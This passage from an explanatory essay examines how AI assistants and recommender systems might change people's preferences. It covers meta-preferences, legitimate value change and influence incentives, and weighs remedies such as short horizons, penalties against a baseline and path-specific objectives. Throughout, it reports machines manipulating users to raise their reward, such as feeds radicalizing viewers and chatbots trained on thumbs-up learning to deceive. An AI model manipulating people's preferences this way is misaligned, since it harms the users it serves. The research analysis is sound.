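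The drinks game shows how the proof works:

1. Whatever nature does, at least one drink comes up on no more than a third of the mornings. A code that ignores this drink and gives each of the others its own cup earns at least 2T/3.
2. Each morning, nature uses the history to work out how likely Harriet and Robbie are to get each drink right. They can randomize, but they can't coordinate their random choices.
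3. Suppose they would get coffee right more than half the time, and tea as well. Then Robbie must answer one cup with coffee more than half the time and the other cup with tea more than half the time. Whichever cup Harriet puts out for juice, he makes juice less than half the time.
4. So there is always a drink that they get right at most half the time. Nature makes Harriet want that drink, and they can expect to earn no more than T/2 in total.

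Their regret is therefore at least 2T/3 − T/2 = T/6. With N preferences and N − 1 signals, the same argument gives regret of at least T(N − 2)/(2N). The proof works only if Harriet has fewer signals than preferences.

These limits apply to α = 1, not to the lower target in the guarantees. In the drinks game, the lower target could be as little as 0.632 × 2/3, or about 0.42 per round. The proof shows only that nature can hold the players to 0.5, so it doesn't rule out the weaker guarantee. With five preferences and four signals, the lower target is at least 0.632 × 4/5, or about 0.506, which is slightly above 0.5, so the same proof does rule it out.

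This proof treats nature as an opponent that always chooses the preference Harriet and Robbie handle worst. A real machine might instead make Harriet fonder of whatever it serves. The guarantees don't apply in that case, though the proof doesn't show that Robbie must do badly.

Low regret would also mean less if Robbie could change what Harriet wants. Suppose she wants tea, but he serves coffee for ten mornings, after which she wants coffee every day. They lose ten points in total, so their average regret goes to zero. Assistance regret compares their score with the best code for the preferences Harriet actually came to have, not for those she would have had with a different assistant. Alice's soothing assistant could score well in the same way, which is why the group tries, in other work, to remove the incentive to influence people.

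The guarantees are therefore best suited to changes that would happen whatever the machine did, such as those caused by the Sirens' song or an illness. They could also cover Alice's wish for fast food if she would have developed it anyway, but not the change her assistant caused by soothing her. They may also not cover many of the changes between 2019 and 2099, if machines spend those eighty years teaching, entertaining and advising people. Russell's constitution would still allow amendments, but machines would have helped form the views of the people voting on them.

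## Preferences about how one's preferences may change

A useful machine can't avoid changing people's preferences, so Russell suggests that it could learn their meta-preferences, which are preferences about which ways of changing their preferences are acceptable (p. 243). Robbie could then affect what Harriet wants, but only in ways she accepts.

### Processes and directions

Russell limits meta-preferences to the process of change, not its direction. He reasons that someone who wants her preferences to move in a particular direction often already has the new preference. If Harriet says she wants to want less cake, she already prefers a future in which she eats less of it, but she lacks the ability to act on that preference. Russell concludes that she really wants a change in her "cognitive architecture", his term for whatever turns underlying preferences into behavior.

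This works for cake but not for every such wish. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes to like them, to avoid missing out on mushroom cooking. More self-control would only get this person to eat mushrooms without enjoying them. Granting the wish requires changing their taste from dislike to liking. Ashton and Franklin argue that a recommender system, the software that picks what a user sees, could trap people in tastes they don't want if it ignored such wishes.

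Russell's ranking of whole lives can accommodate the mushroom example, but Robbie then has to learn which changes people want as well as which processes they accept. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue that he needs to learn both. They add that a weak wish to have different preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong preference. If Harriet loves cake and only mildly wishes she didn't, Robbie should probably let her eat it.

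### Why anyone would choose to be changed

Russell gives three examples of processes people might accept: traveling and living among many cultures, joining a community that explores a wide range of moral traditions, and spending time alone thinking hard about life. He calls these preference-neutral, because a person doesn't expect them to push her preferences in a particular direction. Neutrality isn't enough, since few people expect to improve their preferences by "whacking themselves on the head". He compares an acceptable process to an experiment, because nobody knows the result beforehand but the person expects to be better off for having run it.

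The comparison partly resolves his puzzle about why Harriet, who prefers A to B, would choose an experience she knows will make her prefer B. If the process is neutral, she doesn't know it will have that effect. She may come home from a year abroad preferring A even more strongly.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the remaining puzzle. Harriet now values A 2 points more than B. She thinks a year abroad is equally likely to leave her valuing A 6 points more than B, or B 2 points more than A. The average is still 2 points in favor of A, so the year is neutral. When she returns, she will choose whichever she then prefers.

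- Suppose the year only teaches her what she wanted all along. If she stays home and picks A, she can expect to be 2 points better off than with B. If she goes, she has an even chance of picking A and gaining 6 points, and otherwise picks B, so she can expect 3. The year is worth 1 point.
- Suppose the year changes what she wants, and she judges the result by her present preferences. A is then worth 2 points more than B whatever happens. If she stays, she gets those 2 points. If she goes, she has only an even chance of picking A, so she can expect 1. The year costs 1 point.

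An experiment is valuable because it provides information. A neutral process that provides none can still lead Harriet to choose what she now doesn't want, so she needs some further reason to go. She might think that preferences formed after seeing more of the world are better to have, and value having them at more than 1 point. Her meta-preference then justifies the trip, and the trip's neutrality matters much less. Real travel involves both learning and changes in preferences, so the answer for an actual year abroad probably falls between the two cases.

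### Nudges, aids and altruism

Russell compares acceptable ways of changing preferences with nudges, which steer people's choices without restricting them. In his example, an employer arranges the options so that employees make better choices about saving for retirement. He doubts that nudges change only behavior. If employees keep saving after the nudge is gone, either their preferences have changed or the way they act on them has, and he suspects a bit of both. He also objects that people who design nudges always rely on someone's definition of a better life and assume everyone shares it.

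He would rather design aids that help people act on the preferences they already have. Such an aid might highlight the long-term consequences of a decision and teach people to recognize their early signs. Behavioral scientists call similar interventions "boosts," which Franklin and colleagues describe as promoting people's capabilities. An aid like this would suit Harriet and her cake, but it isn't obviously neutral, because it favors her concern for next year over her enjoyment of lunch. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people may feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Those people might well feel that a machine that keeps prompting them to reflect is pushing them toward someone else's idea of good judgment.

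Carroll and colleagues review tests that philosophers have proposed for whether a nudge is legitimate. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that it is legitimate if the person is better off by their own judgment afterwards. A nudge that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist would pass this test, because he is glad of the change. Richard Pettigrew therefore suggests that the person should approve of the nudge both before and after it, and Bob wouldn't have approved beforehand. Pettigrew bases approval on an overall judgment that gives some weight to what the person values at other times, so Diana could approve of a nudge to exercise even while she is too tired to want one.

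Russell expects people to want to go much further than nudges. He mentions having every high-school student spend a few months in at least two other cultures. He then considers reforms that would make each person care more about the welfare of others and reduce sadism, pride and envy. He finds it tempting to use machines for this, but urges "extreme caution" (p. 245) about engineering preferences on a global scale. However, his own cultural movement toward autonomy would also engineer preferences on that scale.

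Another reason for caution, which he doesn't give here, is that a machine that maximized satisfaction would have reason to make people more altruistic even if they never did anything for each other. For example, suppose two people each have a welfare of 10, and each person's satisfaction is their own welfare plus c times the other's. Raising c from 0 to 0.5 increases their total satisfaction from 20 to 30 without increasing either person's welfare.

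### Legitimate value change

Many people would object to a machine secretly making everyone kinder, even if they thought kindness was good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that preventing harmful shifts in values would require a way to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and cite Nora Ammann's work on the problem. Ammann judges legitimacy by how a change comes about, regardless of what the person ends up valuing.

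Ammann illustrates this with two people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to jazz and going to concerts until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. They acquire the same taste, but Elsa's change seems illegitimate because she had little control over it, whereas Daniel directed his own change and could have stopped at any point.

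This standard handles some cases better than neutrality does. Daniel's listening wasn't neutral, because he hoped to come to love jazz, but hardly anyone would object to his listening. A cult that picked a musical style at random for each recruit would be neutral from the recruit's point of view, but it would be no more acceptable than Elsa's.

The standard is less clear when a machine influences someone's preferences. Ammann's third character, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system shows Finley many videos about it. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to like jazz either, and the system may have made it harder to stop and reflect. Ammann considers this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and offers self-determination as a starting point for a theory. The standard is also demanding, and Ammann accepts that it would generally forbid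 pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful.

### When the machine can predict the result

Russell acknowledges that some people may strongly disagree with him about which processes are neutral. Devout parents, for example, might expect a few months in two other cultures to weaken their child's faith, and they might be right. To them, his proposal for high-school students would look like an attempt to change their child's religion.

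Neutrality also depends on how much a person knows, because Russell defines it by what she anticipates. Suppose Robbie's data on thousands of travelers like Harriet show that a year in one country would probably make her more religious and a year in another less so. Harriet doesn't anticipate either effect. Robbie can then influence how religious she becomes by choosing which country to suggest, even though she considers both trips neutral.

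Designers could require a process to be neutral by Robbie's forecast as well. If the number θ measures how strongly Harriet holds some preference, his expected value for θ_{t+1} would have to equal θ_t. But the better he is at predicting her, the fewer processes will pass. If he could predict her perfectly, his expected value would be her actual future preference, so a process would count as neutral only if it left that preference unchanged, and almost any experience worth having would fail.

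Robbie could also tell Harriet what he expects. Ashton and Franklin propose that if a recommender system can predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it should ask the user before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content. A warning would respect Harriet's choice, but a forecast good enough for informed consent would also make the trip no longer neutral for her. If Robbie tells her that it will probably lead her from A to B, she faces Russell's original puzzle again. She could still reasonably go if she ranked the life with the change above the life without it, but she would then be consenting to the change to B as well as to the process that causes it.

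### Changing the meta-preferences

Ashton and Franklin concede that asking for consent wouldn't end manipulation. A recommender system could first change people's meta-preferences, or how they feel about their own preferences, and then change those preferences with their permission. Ashton and Franklin don't know how easy this would be, but they argue that meta-preferences are more stable. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, although a chronic illness could affect both. The unstable goals of seriously ill patients give some reason to doubt that stability, though a goal such as living longer isn't a meta-preference.

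Robbie could look for a still higher preference, about how Harriet's meta-preferences may change, but that preference could change too. Carroll and colleagues describe the economist David George's answer that most changes affect only people's ordinary preferences, and that their preferences about those preferences can still serve as a standard as long as the two don't change together. This is reasonable for everyday life but less reassuring about a machine that needs permission, because it would gain by changing both together.

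Asking what Harriet would want under ideal conditions doesn't avoid the problem either. Those conditions usually include full information, rational reflection and plenty of time. Franklin and colleagues observe that choosing them expresses a meta-preference, because it favors preferences formed under those conditions over others.

### Finding out what people accept

Russell's third principle relies on behavior, but everyday behavior may reveal little about meta-preferences. Finley's click on another jazz video doesn't show whether Finley welcomes how the videos are changing his or her tastes, so Robbie would probably have to ask.

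Research on ordinary preferences suggests that asking people general questions may not reveal much about what they prefer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examines data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of an AI system's answers mattered to them, and then rated 29,347 answers. Features that the survey hadn't asked about, such as length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as textual measures of the seven qualities. People's written comments were more informative than their survey answers. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, whereas the priorities people stated in the survey didn't predict that weight. If meta-preferences work the same way, Robbie would learn more by asking Harriet about a change he has just noticed in her than by asking how much she values autonomy.

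Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender system could tell a user it has inferred that they like 1970s musicals, and ask whether this matches their preferences more broadly. If the user says it doesn't, the system can treat their recent viewing as an anomaly.

The wording of a question can also influence the answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that rewording a question about people's preferences for behavior in a simple grid world shifted their answers toward the pattern the researchers wanted, though the effect was fairly small. In a version with chance events, the wording had a significant effect in an unintended direction. Robbie's question about whether a change is acceptable could therefore influence the meta-preference he is trying to learn.

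### A reward for the change itself

Even if Robbie knew Harriet's meta-preferences, the standard DR-MDP would give him no direct way to represent them. Its reward for a step, R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), depends on what the machine did and what happened in the world, but not on how the person's preferences changed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting reward functions evaluate transitions between reward functions. One way to write this, in notation made up for illustration, is:

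R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + M_θ(θ_t, a_t, θ_{t+1})

M_θ is the value that a person with preferences θ places on a change in preferences from θ_t to θ_{t+1} caused by action a_t. A utility function over whole trajectories could already include this judgment, but M_θ would represent it separately for each step, which might make it easier to learn and apply to new situations.

It could also distinguish Bob from Diana, whose cases are identical in the original model. Both initially score the machine's influence at −100 and inaction at 10. Suppose Diana adds 150 for becoming energetic through a nudge, while Bob subtracts 150 for becoming a conspiracy theorist through videos (both figures are invented). Diana's first nudge then scores 50, better than inaction, and Bob's first video scores −250.

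Bob's penalty may not protect him for long. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores each further video at 100. If the machine adds up the scores he gives at each step, then without the penalty, showing him videos beats inaction over any period of three steps or more. With the penalty, it takes four steps, when the videos total 50 and inaction totals 40. A larger penalty would only delay this result. A fixed limit on what the machine may do would be safer than a penalty that later rewards can outweigh.

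Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take this approach. Their machine tries to improve a person's well-being, but may use only policies that satisfy five constraints, which they call meta-preferences:

- It must limit conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values.
- The person must largely approve of the course of events when looking back at the end.
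- It must limit how far and how fast the person's preferences move from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- It must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- The less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it must keep their options open.

Bob would approve when looking back, so the other constraints would have to protect him. Kanwal and Tran say their five constraints are "not uniquely correct" and leave the numerical limits open. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone whose preferences are already heading toward addiction. Because they chose the constraints themselves, drawing on research about people in general, Robbie would still have to find out whether Harriet accepts them.

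Their limit on influence has a surprising connection to Russell's idea of neutrality. At each time t it measures the distance between the average preference under the machine's policy π and the average under the baseline π_0:

Δ_θ(t; π, π_0) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_{π_0}[θ_t])

This distance must stay below a maximum at every step, and its sum over time must stay within a budget. Suppose Harriet gives the welfare of others a weight of 0.5, and would keep doing so under the baseline. A course that reliably raised the weight to 0.6 would use 0.1 of the budget at every step afterwards. A retreat that was equally likely to raise it to 0.9 or lower it to 0.1 would use none of the budget, because the average would still be 0.5. Yet the retreat seems to need more scrutiny than the course. Designers could detect the retreat's influence by comparing the full range of possible outcomes instead of the averages,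 but they would then also have to count Harriet's year abroad as influence.

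## Removing the machine's reason to manipulate people

Limits on a machine's influence are easier to rely on if the machine has nothing to gain by getting around them. Russell thinks it often will have something to gain. An intelligent machine might deliberately change what people want, he argues, because this would make their preferences "easier to satisfy" (p. 243). If Robbie earned points whenever Harriet enjoyed her dinner, he could earn them by learning to cook the elaborate dishes she likes or by getting her to like toast.

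### Feeds that maximize clicks

Russell's main example is the social media feed (pp. 8–9). Companies typically design its algorithm to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items it presents. Russell argues that the algorithm can do this better by making people more predictable than by just showing them what they already like, because it can then show them items they are very likely to click on. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. An algorithm that is rewarded for clicks and can learn what produces them can therefore push people toward such views without having any political aims.

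For example, suppose a user sees ten items a day and clicks on four (these numbers are invented). If the feed switched to more extreme items, she would click on only two a day for the first 20 days, but on seven a day after that. The feed would lose 40 clicks and then gain three a day, so it would come out ahead on the 34th day. An algorithm that maximized only the next click would not make the switch, because the switch would make that click less likely. In his later essay, Russell accordingly ties the manipulation to the algorithms' "long-term objective". Whether real feeds have changed people this way is an empirical question.

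Russell calls a ban on machines changing human preferences "completely impossible" (p. 243), since any useful machine is likely to affect what people want. A more realistic goal is to accept that influence but remove the machines' reason to seek it.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

The case of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more if he saw some, shows how the incentive arises. In the model that Carroll and colleagues use, the machine has two options at each step. It can show Bob the videos, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which leaves him as he naturally is or returns him to that state. Bob scores the options as follows:

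| Who is scoring | Videos | Nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he naturally is | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the machine maximizes the sum of the scores that Bob gives at the time, Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. A recommender system trained to maximize clicks over a long period does roughly this, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. The first video scores −100 and each later one scores 100, which gives these totals:

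| Number of steps | Videos at every step | Nothing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over three or more steps, the machine does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist immediately and keeping him one. It accepts one very bad score in return for many good ones, and it never has to misjudge what he wants.

One could object that −100 understates how much Bob minds. If the machine ran for ten steps, he could score the first video at −1,000, and doing nothing would again score highest. Carroll and colleagues reply that Bob the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep answering each other with more extreme scores forever.

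### Influence incentives and long horizons

To say that a machine has influenced Bob, one has to say how his preferences would otherwise have developed. Carroll and colleagues compare the machine's policy π with the inaction policy π_noop, under which it does nothing at every step. Suppose the machine plans for H steps, a number known as its horizon. Over that time Bob's preferences follow some course θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_{H−1}, and each policy makes some courses more likely than others. The policy π influences Bob if

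P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).

A machine has an influence incentive if every policy that is best by its objective influences the person. In Bob's case, the machine has no influence incentive over two steps, because doing nothing is best, but it does have one over three steps.

This definition also includes side effects. Carroll and colleagues imagine a machine that is rewarded only for acting at random. If random actions change people, every optimal policy influences them, so under this definition the machine has an incentive to influence people, even though changing them earns it no extra reward.

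Their Theorem 1 concerns a simple setting with two possible sets of preferences, where chance plays no part. Only an action by the machine can move the person from the first set to the second, and the person can never go back. In this setting, a machine with a long enough horizon will always bring about the change if it would raise the person's long-run average real-time score above any level possible without it. This is because making the change loses only a limited amount of score, while the higher scores continue for as long as the machine runs.

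Harriet's running is an example. The two runs she dislikes score −4 in total and each later run scores 3, so Robbie has an influence incentive if he maximizes real-time reward and plans at least four weeks ahead. Bob's case is similar, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover it because he changes back when the videos stop.

The theorem does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. A long horizon gives the machine the same kind of reason to get Harriet running as to make Bob a conspiracy theorist, so a method that removes the incentive entirely may prevent both.

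### Short horizons and clickbait

Shortening the planning horizon removes some of these incentives. A machine that plans five steps ahead can't learn a form of manipulation that takes ten. There is also less time for the gains from changing someone to outweigh the losses, which is why the machine doesn't manipulate Bob when it plans only two steps ahead.

But a short horizon can also hide the harm that influence does later. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which attracts readers today but makes them trust the feed less afterward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting reader gets 5 points from a day of ordinary news and 8 from a day of clickbait. After one day of clickbait she no longer trusts the feed, and gets only 2 points a day from anything it shows her.

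| What the feed shows over five days | Total |
|---|---|
| Clickbait on the first day | 16 |
| News every day | 25 |
| News for four days, then clickbait | 28 |

A machine that plans one day at a time chooses clickbait on the first day, because clickbait is worth 8 that day and news is worth 5. A machine that plans for all five days shows news first and leaves clickbait until the end. If the feed has no last day and the machine makes a new five-day plan every morning, it shows news every day, because the best plan always starts with news.

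Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that a longer horizon could also let a system discover how to addict its users, so there may be no single horizon that prevents both problems.

An incentive to influence people can even appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one of their examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. Influence is the better choice only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who checked horizons of 5 and 20 steps would miss the incentive.

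Short horizons also make machines less useful. Robbie would never persuade Harriet to start the piano if the first months of practice were unpleasant and he considered only the next day. And a short horizon doesn't help Bob if someone else has already made him a conspiracy theorist. At the next step the videos score 100 and doing nothing scores −100, so the machine keeps showing him the videos.

Training chatbots on people's immediate reactions raises a similar concern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines preference models, which developers use to train AI assistants to give replies that people like. The preference model sometimes favored, though not strongly, replies that could weaken users' control over their own judgments, for example by settling a question of values that the user should answer. The paper warns that standard training may not reliably reduce the problem if the training data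 mostly captures momentary satisfaction. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes manipulation that emerged when researchers trained a chatbot to earn a thumbs-up from users.

### Penalizing shifts from a safe baseline

Designers could instead keep the long horizon and penalize the machine for changing people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, developed a method for doing this, with Russell and Hadfield-Menell among the co-authors. It has four steps:

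1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it learns how their preferences change.
2. Use the model to predict how a new recommender system would change those preferences, before anyone deploys it.
3. Compare the predicted changes with a baseline that the designers consider safe.
4. Train the recommender to please users by the baseline preferences as well as by the ones it gives them.

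The researchers used two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, which they call a very crude choice because it treats every change as suspect. The second is how the user's preferences would develop naturally, ideally if the user could see all the available content and choose freely among it. Nobody can observe such a user, so they substituted one whose recommender picks items at random.

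They represent a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, and describe the item the user chooses, x_t, in the same terms. The item's value to the user is the product x_t · u_t. The distance from a safe baseline is then

D = Σ E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe].

This distance is large when users like the recommended items but wouldn't have liked them if their preferences had developed under the baseline. The penalized recommender was trained to maximize the sum of three equally weighted scores for the items, based on the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with random recommendations.

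The experiment used simulated users, because nobody can check a real person's true preferences. Each simulated user's preferences were a direction on a circle, and all of them started near 130 degrees. They tended to adopt preferences that suited what they expected to see. They also chose more predictably near two other points on the circle, at 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could gain by moving them there. These were the average scores when the researchers trained the recommenders directly on the simulated users:

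| Preferences used to score the items | Short horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender drove users toward one part of the circle. They liked what it showed them there, but judged by their initial preferences, the items had slightly negative value. The short-horizon recommender pushed users the same way, though less strongly. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both baselines.

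That success follows partly from the training, since the penalized recommender's reward came from the same three scores. The method faces a harder test when designers have to learn from users' choices how preferences change. The researchers trained recommenders on such a learned model and then tried them on the original simulated users. The three scores added up to 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model overestimated the unpenalized recommender's total, predicting 7.17, but still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

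The penalty lowered users' current satisfaction by 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes this drop as slight, but a company whose revenue depends on clicks would probably disagree. Russell expects that rules will eventually prohibit designs that "consistently manipulate preferences" (p. 252), and companies might need such rules before they adopted the penalty.

Large enough rewards can also outweigh a penalty. Under the same three-part score, Bob is safe over any number of steps, because each video loses 100 points by his initial preferences and another 100 by the preferences he would have had, while his later enthusiasm adds only 100. But if he came to score each video at 250, showing the videos would score higher from the 18th step on.

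The researchers designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate people, and they warn that this may not happen in real settings. They also expect real people's preferences to change in more complex ways than the simulated ones. The method has to assume how people's choices reflect their preferences, because a machine can't learn this from behavior alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. The predictions stayed fairly accurate when the researchers made that assumption somewhat wrong, but they tested only one such error.

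### Judging by the preferences people would have had

The second baseline could also serve as the machine's whole objective. At each step, the machine would score its action by the preferences the person would probably have had if it had done nothing. In the notation of the DR-MDP, it would maximize the expected value of

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

Bob would have kept disliking conspiracy theories without the machine's influence, so every video scores −100 and the machine leaves him alone. The rule is also less rigid than always using a person's initial preferences. If Charlie, the user of the therapy chatbot, would have come to question his unhealthy thought patterns without it, the chatbot would start judging its replies by his new view.

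But if Charlie would have stayed stuck, the chatbot would keep using the standards of someone who endorses those patterns. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with this objective doesn't try to help people improve their preferences more than they would have improved anyway.

This objective doesn't always prevent harmful influence either. In the clickbait example, a reader who saw only ordinary news would still trust the feed, and would score a day of clickbait at 8. The machine would therefore show clickbait every day and count 40 points over five days, while the actual reader got 16. The objective leaves out her disillusionment because it uses the scores she would have given if she had never become disillusioned.

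A stricter rule lets the machine maximize real-time reward, but only with policies that leave the person's preferences to evolve exactly as they would have without the machine. By definition, this blocks harmful influence, such as the conspiracy videos and the clickbait, but it also blocks useful influence. Robbie couldn't book Harriet a second run, because the second run makes her like running. Diana's trainer could never nudge her to exercise. Teaching and therapy would suffer most, since the purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot is often to change people. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examine, the only policy this rule allows is to do nothing.

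The rule also comes close to the ban that Russell rejected. It allows preferences to change, but not because of the machine. The limit that Kanwal and Tran proposed in 2026 is more practical because it allows some influence, up to a budget. Where nobody can observe preferences directly, they suggest comparing the choices a person would make in one fixed situation under the machine's policy and under the baseline. For example, designers could estimate which films Harriet would pick from the same list after a year with Robbie and after a year without him. But all influence counts equally against the budget, so good teaching might use it up faster than mediocre propaganda.

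### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the machine's reason to influence people without forbidding the influence itself. A feed can get clicks by showing people good articles or by changing their preferences so that they click more. A path-specific objective gives the machine credit only for clicks gained the first way.

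Farquhar and colleagues call preferences a "delicate" part of the world because it is hard to specify which preferences would be good, and deliberately changing them can easily do harm. Designers first decide which parts of the world are delicate and choose a default policy for the machine. They then forecast how the delicate parts would develop under that policy. When the machine compares its options, it scores each one as if the delicate parts would follow this forecast regardless of which option it chooses. The machine still observes what actually happens and can respond.

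They illustrate this with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way around earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot would have to push them into a river to get past. An ordinary robot pushes them. A robot with a path-specific objective evaluates the short way as if the person would still be blocking it, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the robot takes the short way. Similarly, Robbie could book opera tickets if a friend got Harriet interested in opera, but he would have no reason to create that interest so that he could satisfy it.

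This flexibility has a drawback. Suppose someone else has made Bob a conspiracy theorist, and the machine makes a new forecast at each step from his current preferences. Like the machine with a short horizon, it goes on showing him videos, which keeps him a conspiracy theorist even though the machine had no reason to make him one.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested path-specific objectives on a simulated feed with ten types of users and ten types of articles. Users who clicked came back more often, and all users became more interested in whatever the feed showed them. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but allowed the feed to increase users' loyalty through good recommendations. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15 percent to training time.

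Users' preferences still drifted, even when the feed chose articles at random, and an accurate feed changed people faster because it showed them the same topics more often. Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part of the world is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They suggest political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people are influenced from many directions. But they also describe a user who happens to be most interested in articles that would radicalize them. A feed designed only to show interesting articles would radicalize this user as a side effect. That feed would still have an influence incentive by Carroll and colleagues' definition, because every policy that showed the best articles would also change the user.

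The method is also hard to apply. Designers need a causal model of how the machine affects people and a way to observe at least part of their state of mind. Experiments alone can't measure a path-specific effect over several steps, so designers also need a simulator or further assumptions. Deciding what counts as delicate is an ethical choice. If designers treated a child's curiosity as delicate, a robot tutor would get no credit for learning that came from making the child more curious. If they didn't, the tutor would have an incentive to shape the child's curiosity in whatever way raised its score.

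### What counts as doing nothing

Penalties, natural preferences and path-specific objectives all need some account of how people would develop under a baseline. The baseline for a new feature in an existing app might be the app without it, but the baseline for a whole feed is much less clear. Without a personalized feed, users might see posts in chronological order, see random posts, or close the app and go for a walk, and each would affect them differently.

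A random feed isn't neutral either. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, random recommendations moved users' preferences toward the opposite side from the one the unpenalized recommenders favored. A penalty based on that baseline therefore rewards a recommender for moving people in a particular direction. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, and they admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

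The baseline becomes even harder to define as people spend more of their lives with machines. If Robbie has helped raise Harriet's daughter since birth, nobody can observe what the daughter would have wanted without him. Designers could compare her with children who grew up without robots, but those children would also have had different friends, schools and parents. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline depend on cultural and developmental context, which is sensible but means someone has to choose it for each case. Carroll and colleagues still find the idea of inaction useful for analyzing what an objective would lead a machine to do. Where inaction is especially hard to define, they advise more caution about any influence the machine might have.

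## Weighing a person's past, present and future selves

Even a machine with no reason to change Harriet's preferences has to make decisions for someone whose preferences will change. In his later essay, Russell treats this as a separate problem from manipulation and cites Richard Pettigrew's work on it.

In a 2018 draft of *Choosing for Changing Selves* (published in 2020), Pettigrew describes spending more than a decade unsure whether to adopt a child. He had seen friends who became parents come to value time with their children more than time with their friends. If the same happened to him, he would have made the decision using values he no longer held.

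### A person as a group

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of selves, one for each time in the person's life. He compares the group to a university, which remains the same institution while its members come and go. The present self, like a chief executive, decides for the whole group and then hands over to the next self.

The present self should choose the option a with the highest value of

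V(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) Σ_i α_{s,i} U_{s,i}(a, w_s)

- s is one way things might go, including what the person would value at each time, and w_s is the course of events in s.
- P(s | a) is how likely the present self thinks s is if she chooses a.
- U_{s,i} is the utility function of her self at time i in s, so it shows how much that self values the course of events.
- α_{s,i} is the weight on that self. The weights within each s add up to one.

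The formula uses only the present self's probabilities. Pettigrew reasons that all the selves want true beliefs, so none of them can complain if the present self uses her best estimate. But the other selves could complain if she considered only her own values.

An example with invented numbers shows how the weights matter. Suppose Harriet faces the choice that Russell's career counselor put to Alice, between working in a library and working in a mine. Library work is worth 6 to her present self and 6 to her later self as a librarian. Mining is worth 2 to her present self but 12 to the later self it would produce. If her present self has weight α and her later self has weight 1 − α, the library scores 6 and mining scores 2α + 12(1 − α), or 12 − 10α.

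| Weight on the present self | Library | Mining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 5 |

Harriet should go into mining if the weight is below 0.6 and work in the library if it is above that. Pettigrew has a similar example about Aneri, who can join the police or become a conservation officer. Research suggests that police training makes people value conformity more, so she would probably come to like the job. With his numbers, she should join the police if her present self's weight is below 5/7.

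Unlike real-time reward, the formula has each self score the whole course of events, not just its own moment. Pettigrew's example is Chinara, who would care a lot about her novel while working on it but much less once it was done. Suppose she writes for two years and lives for one more. If she gets nothing she values in the first two years and 1 point in the third, real-time reward gives her a total of 1, so by that measure she should skip the novel if she could get 1 point a year without it. But if her two writing selves value the whole life with the novel at 10 and her last self values it at 1, the equally weighted average is 7, which could easily be enough to make writing worthwhile.

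### The case for averaging

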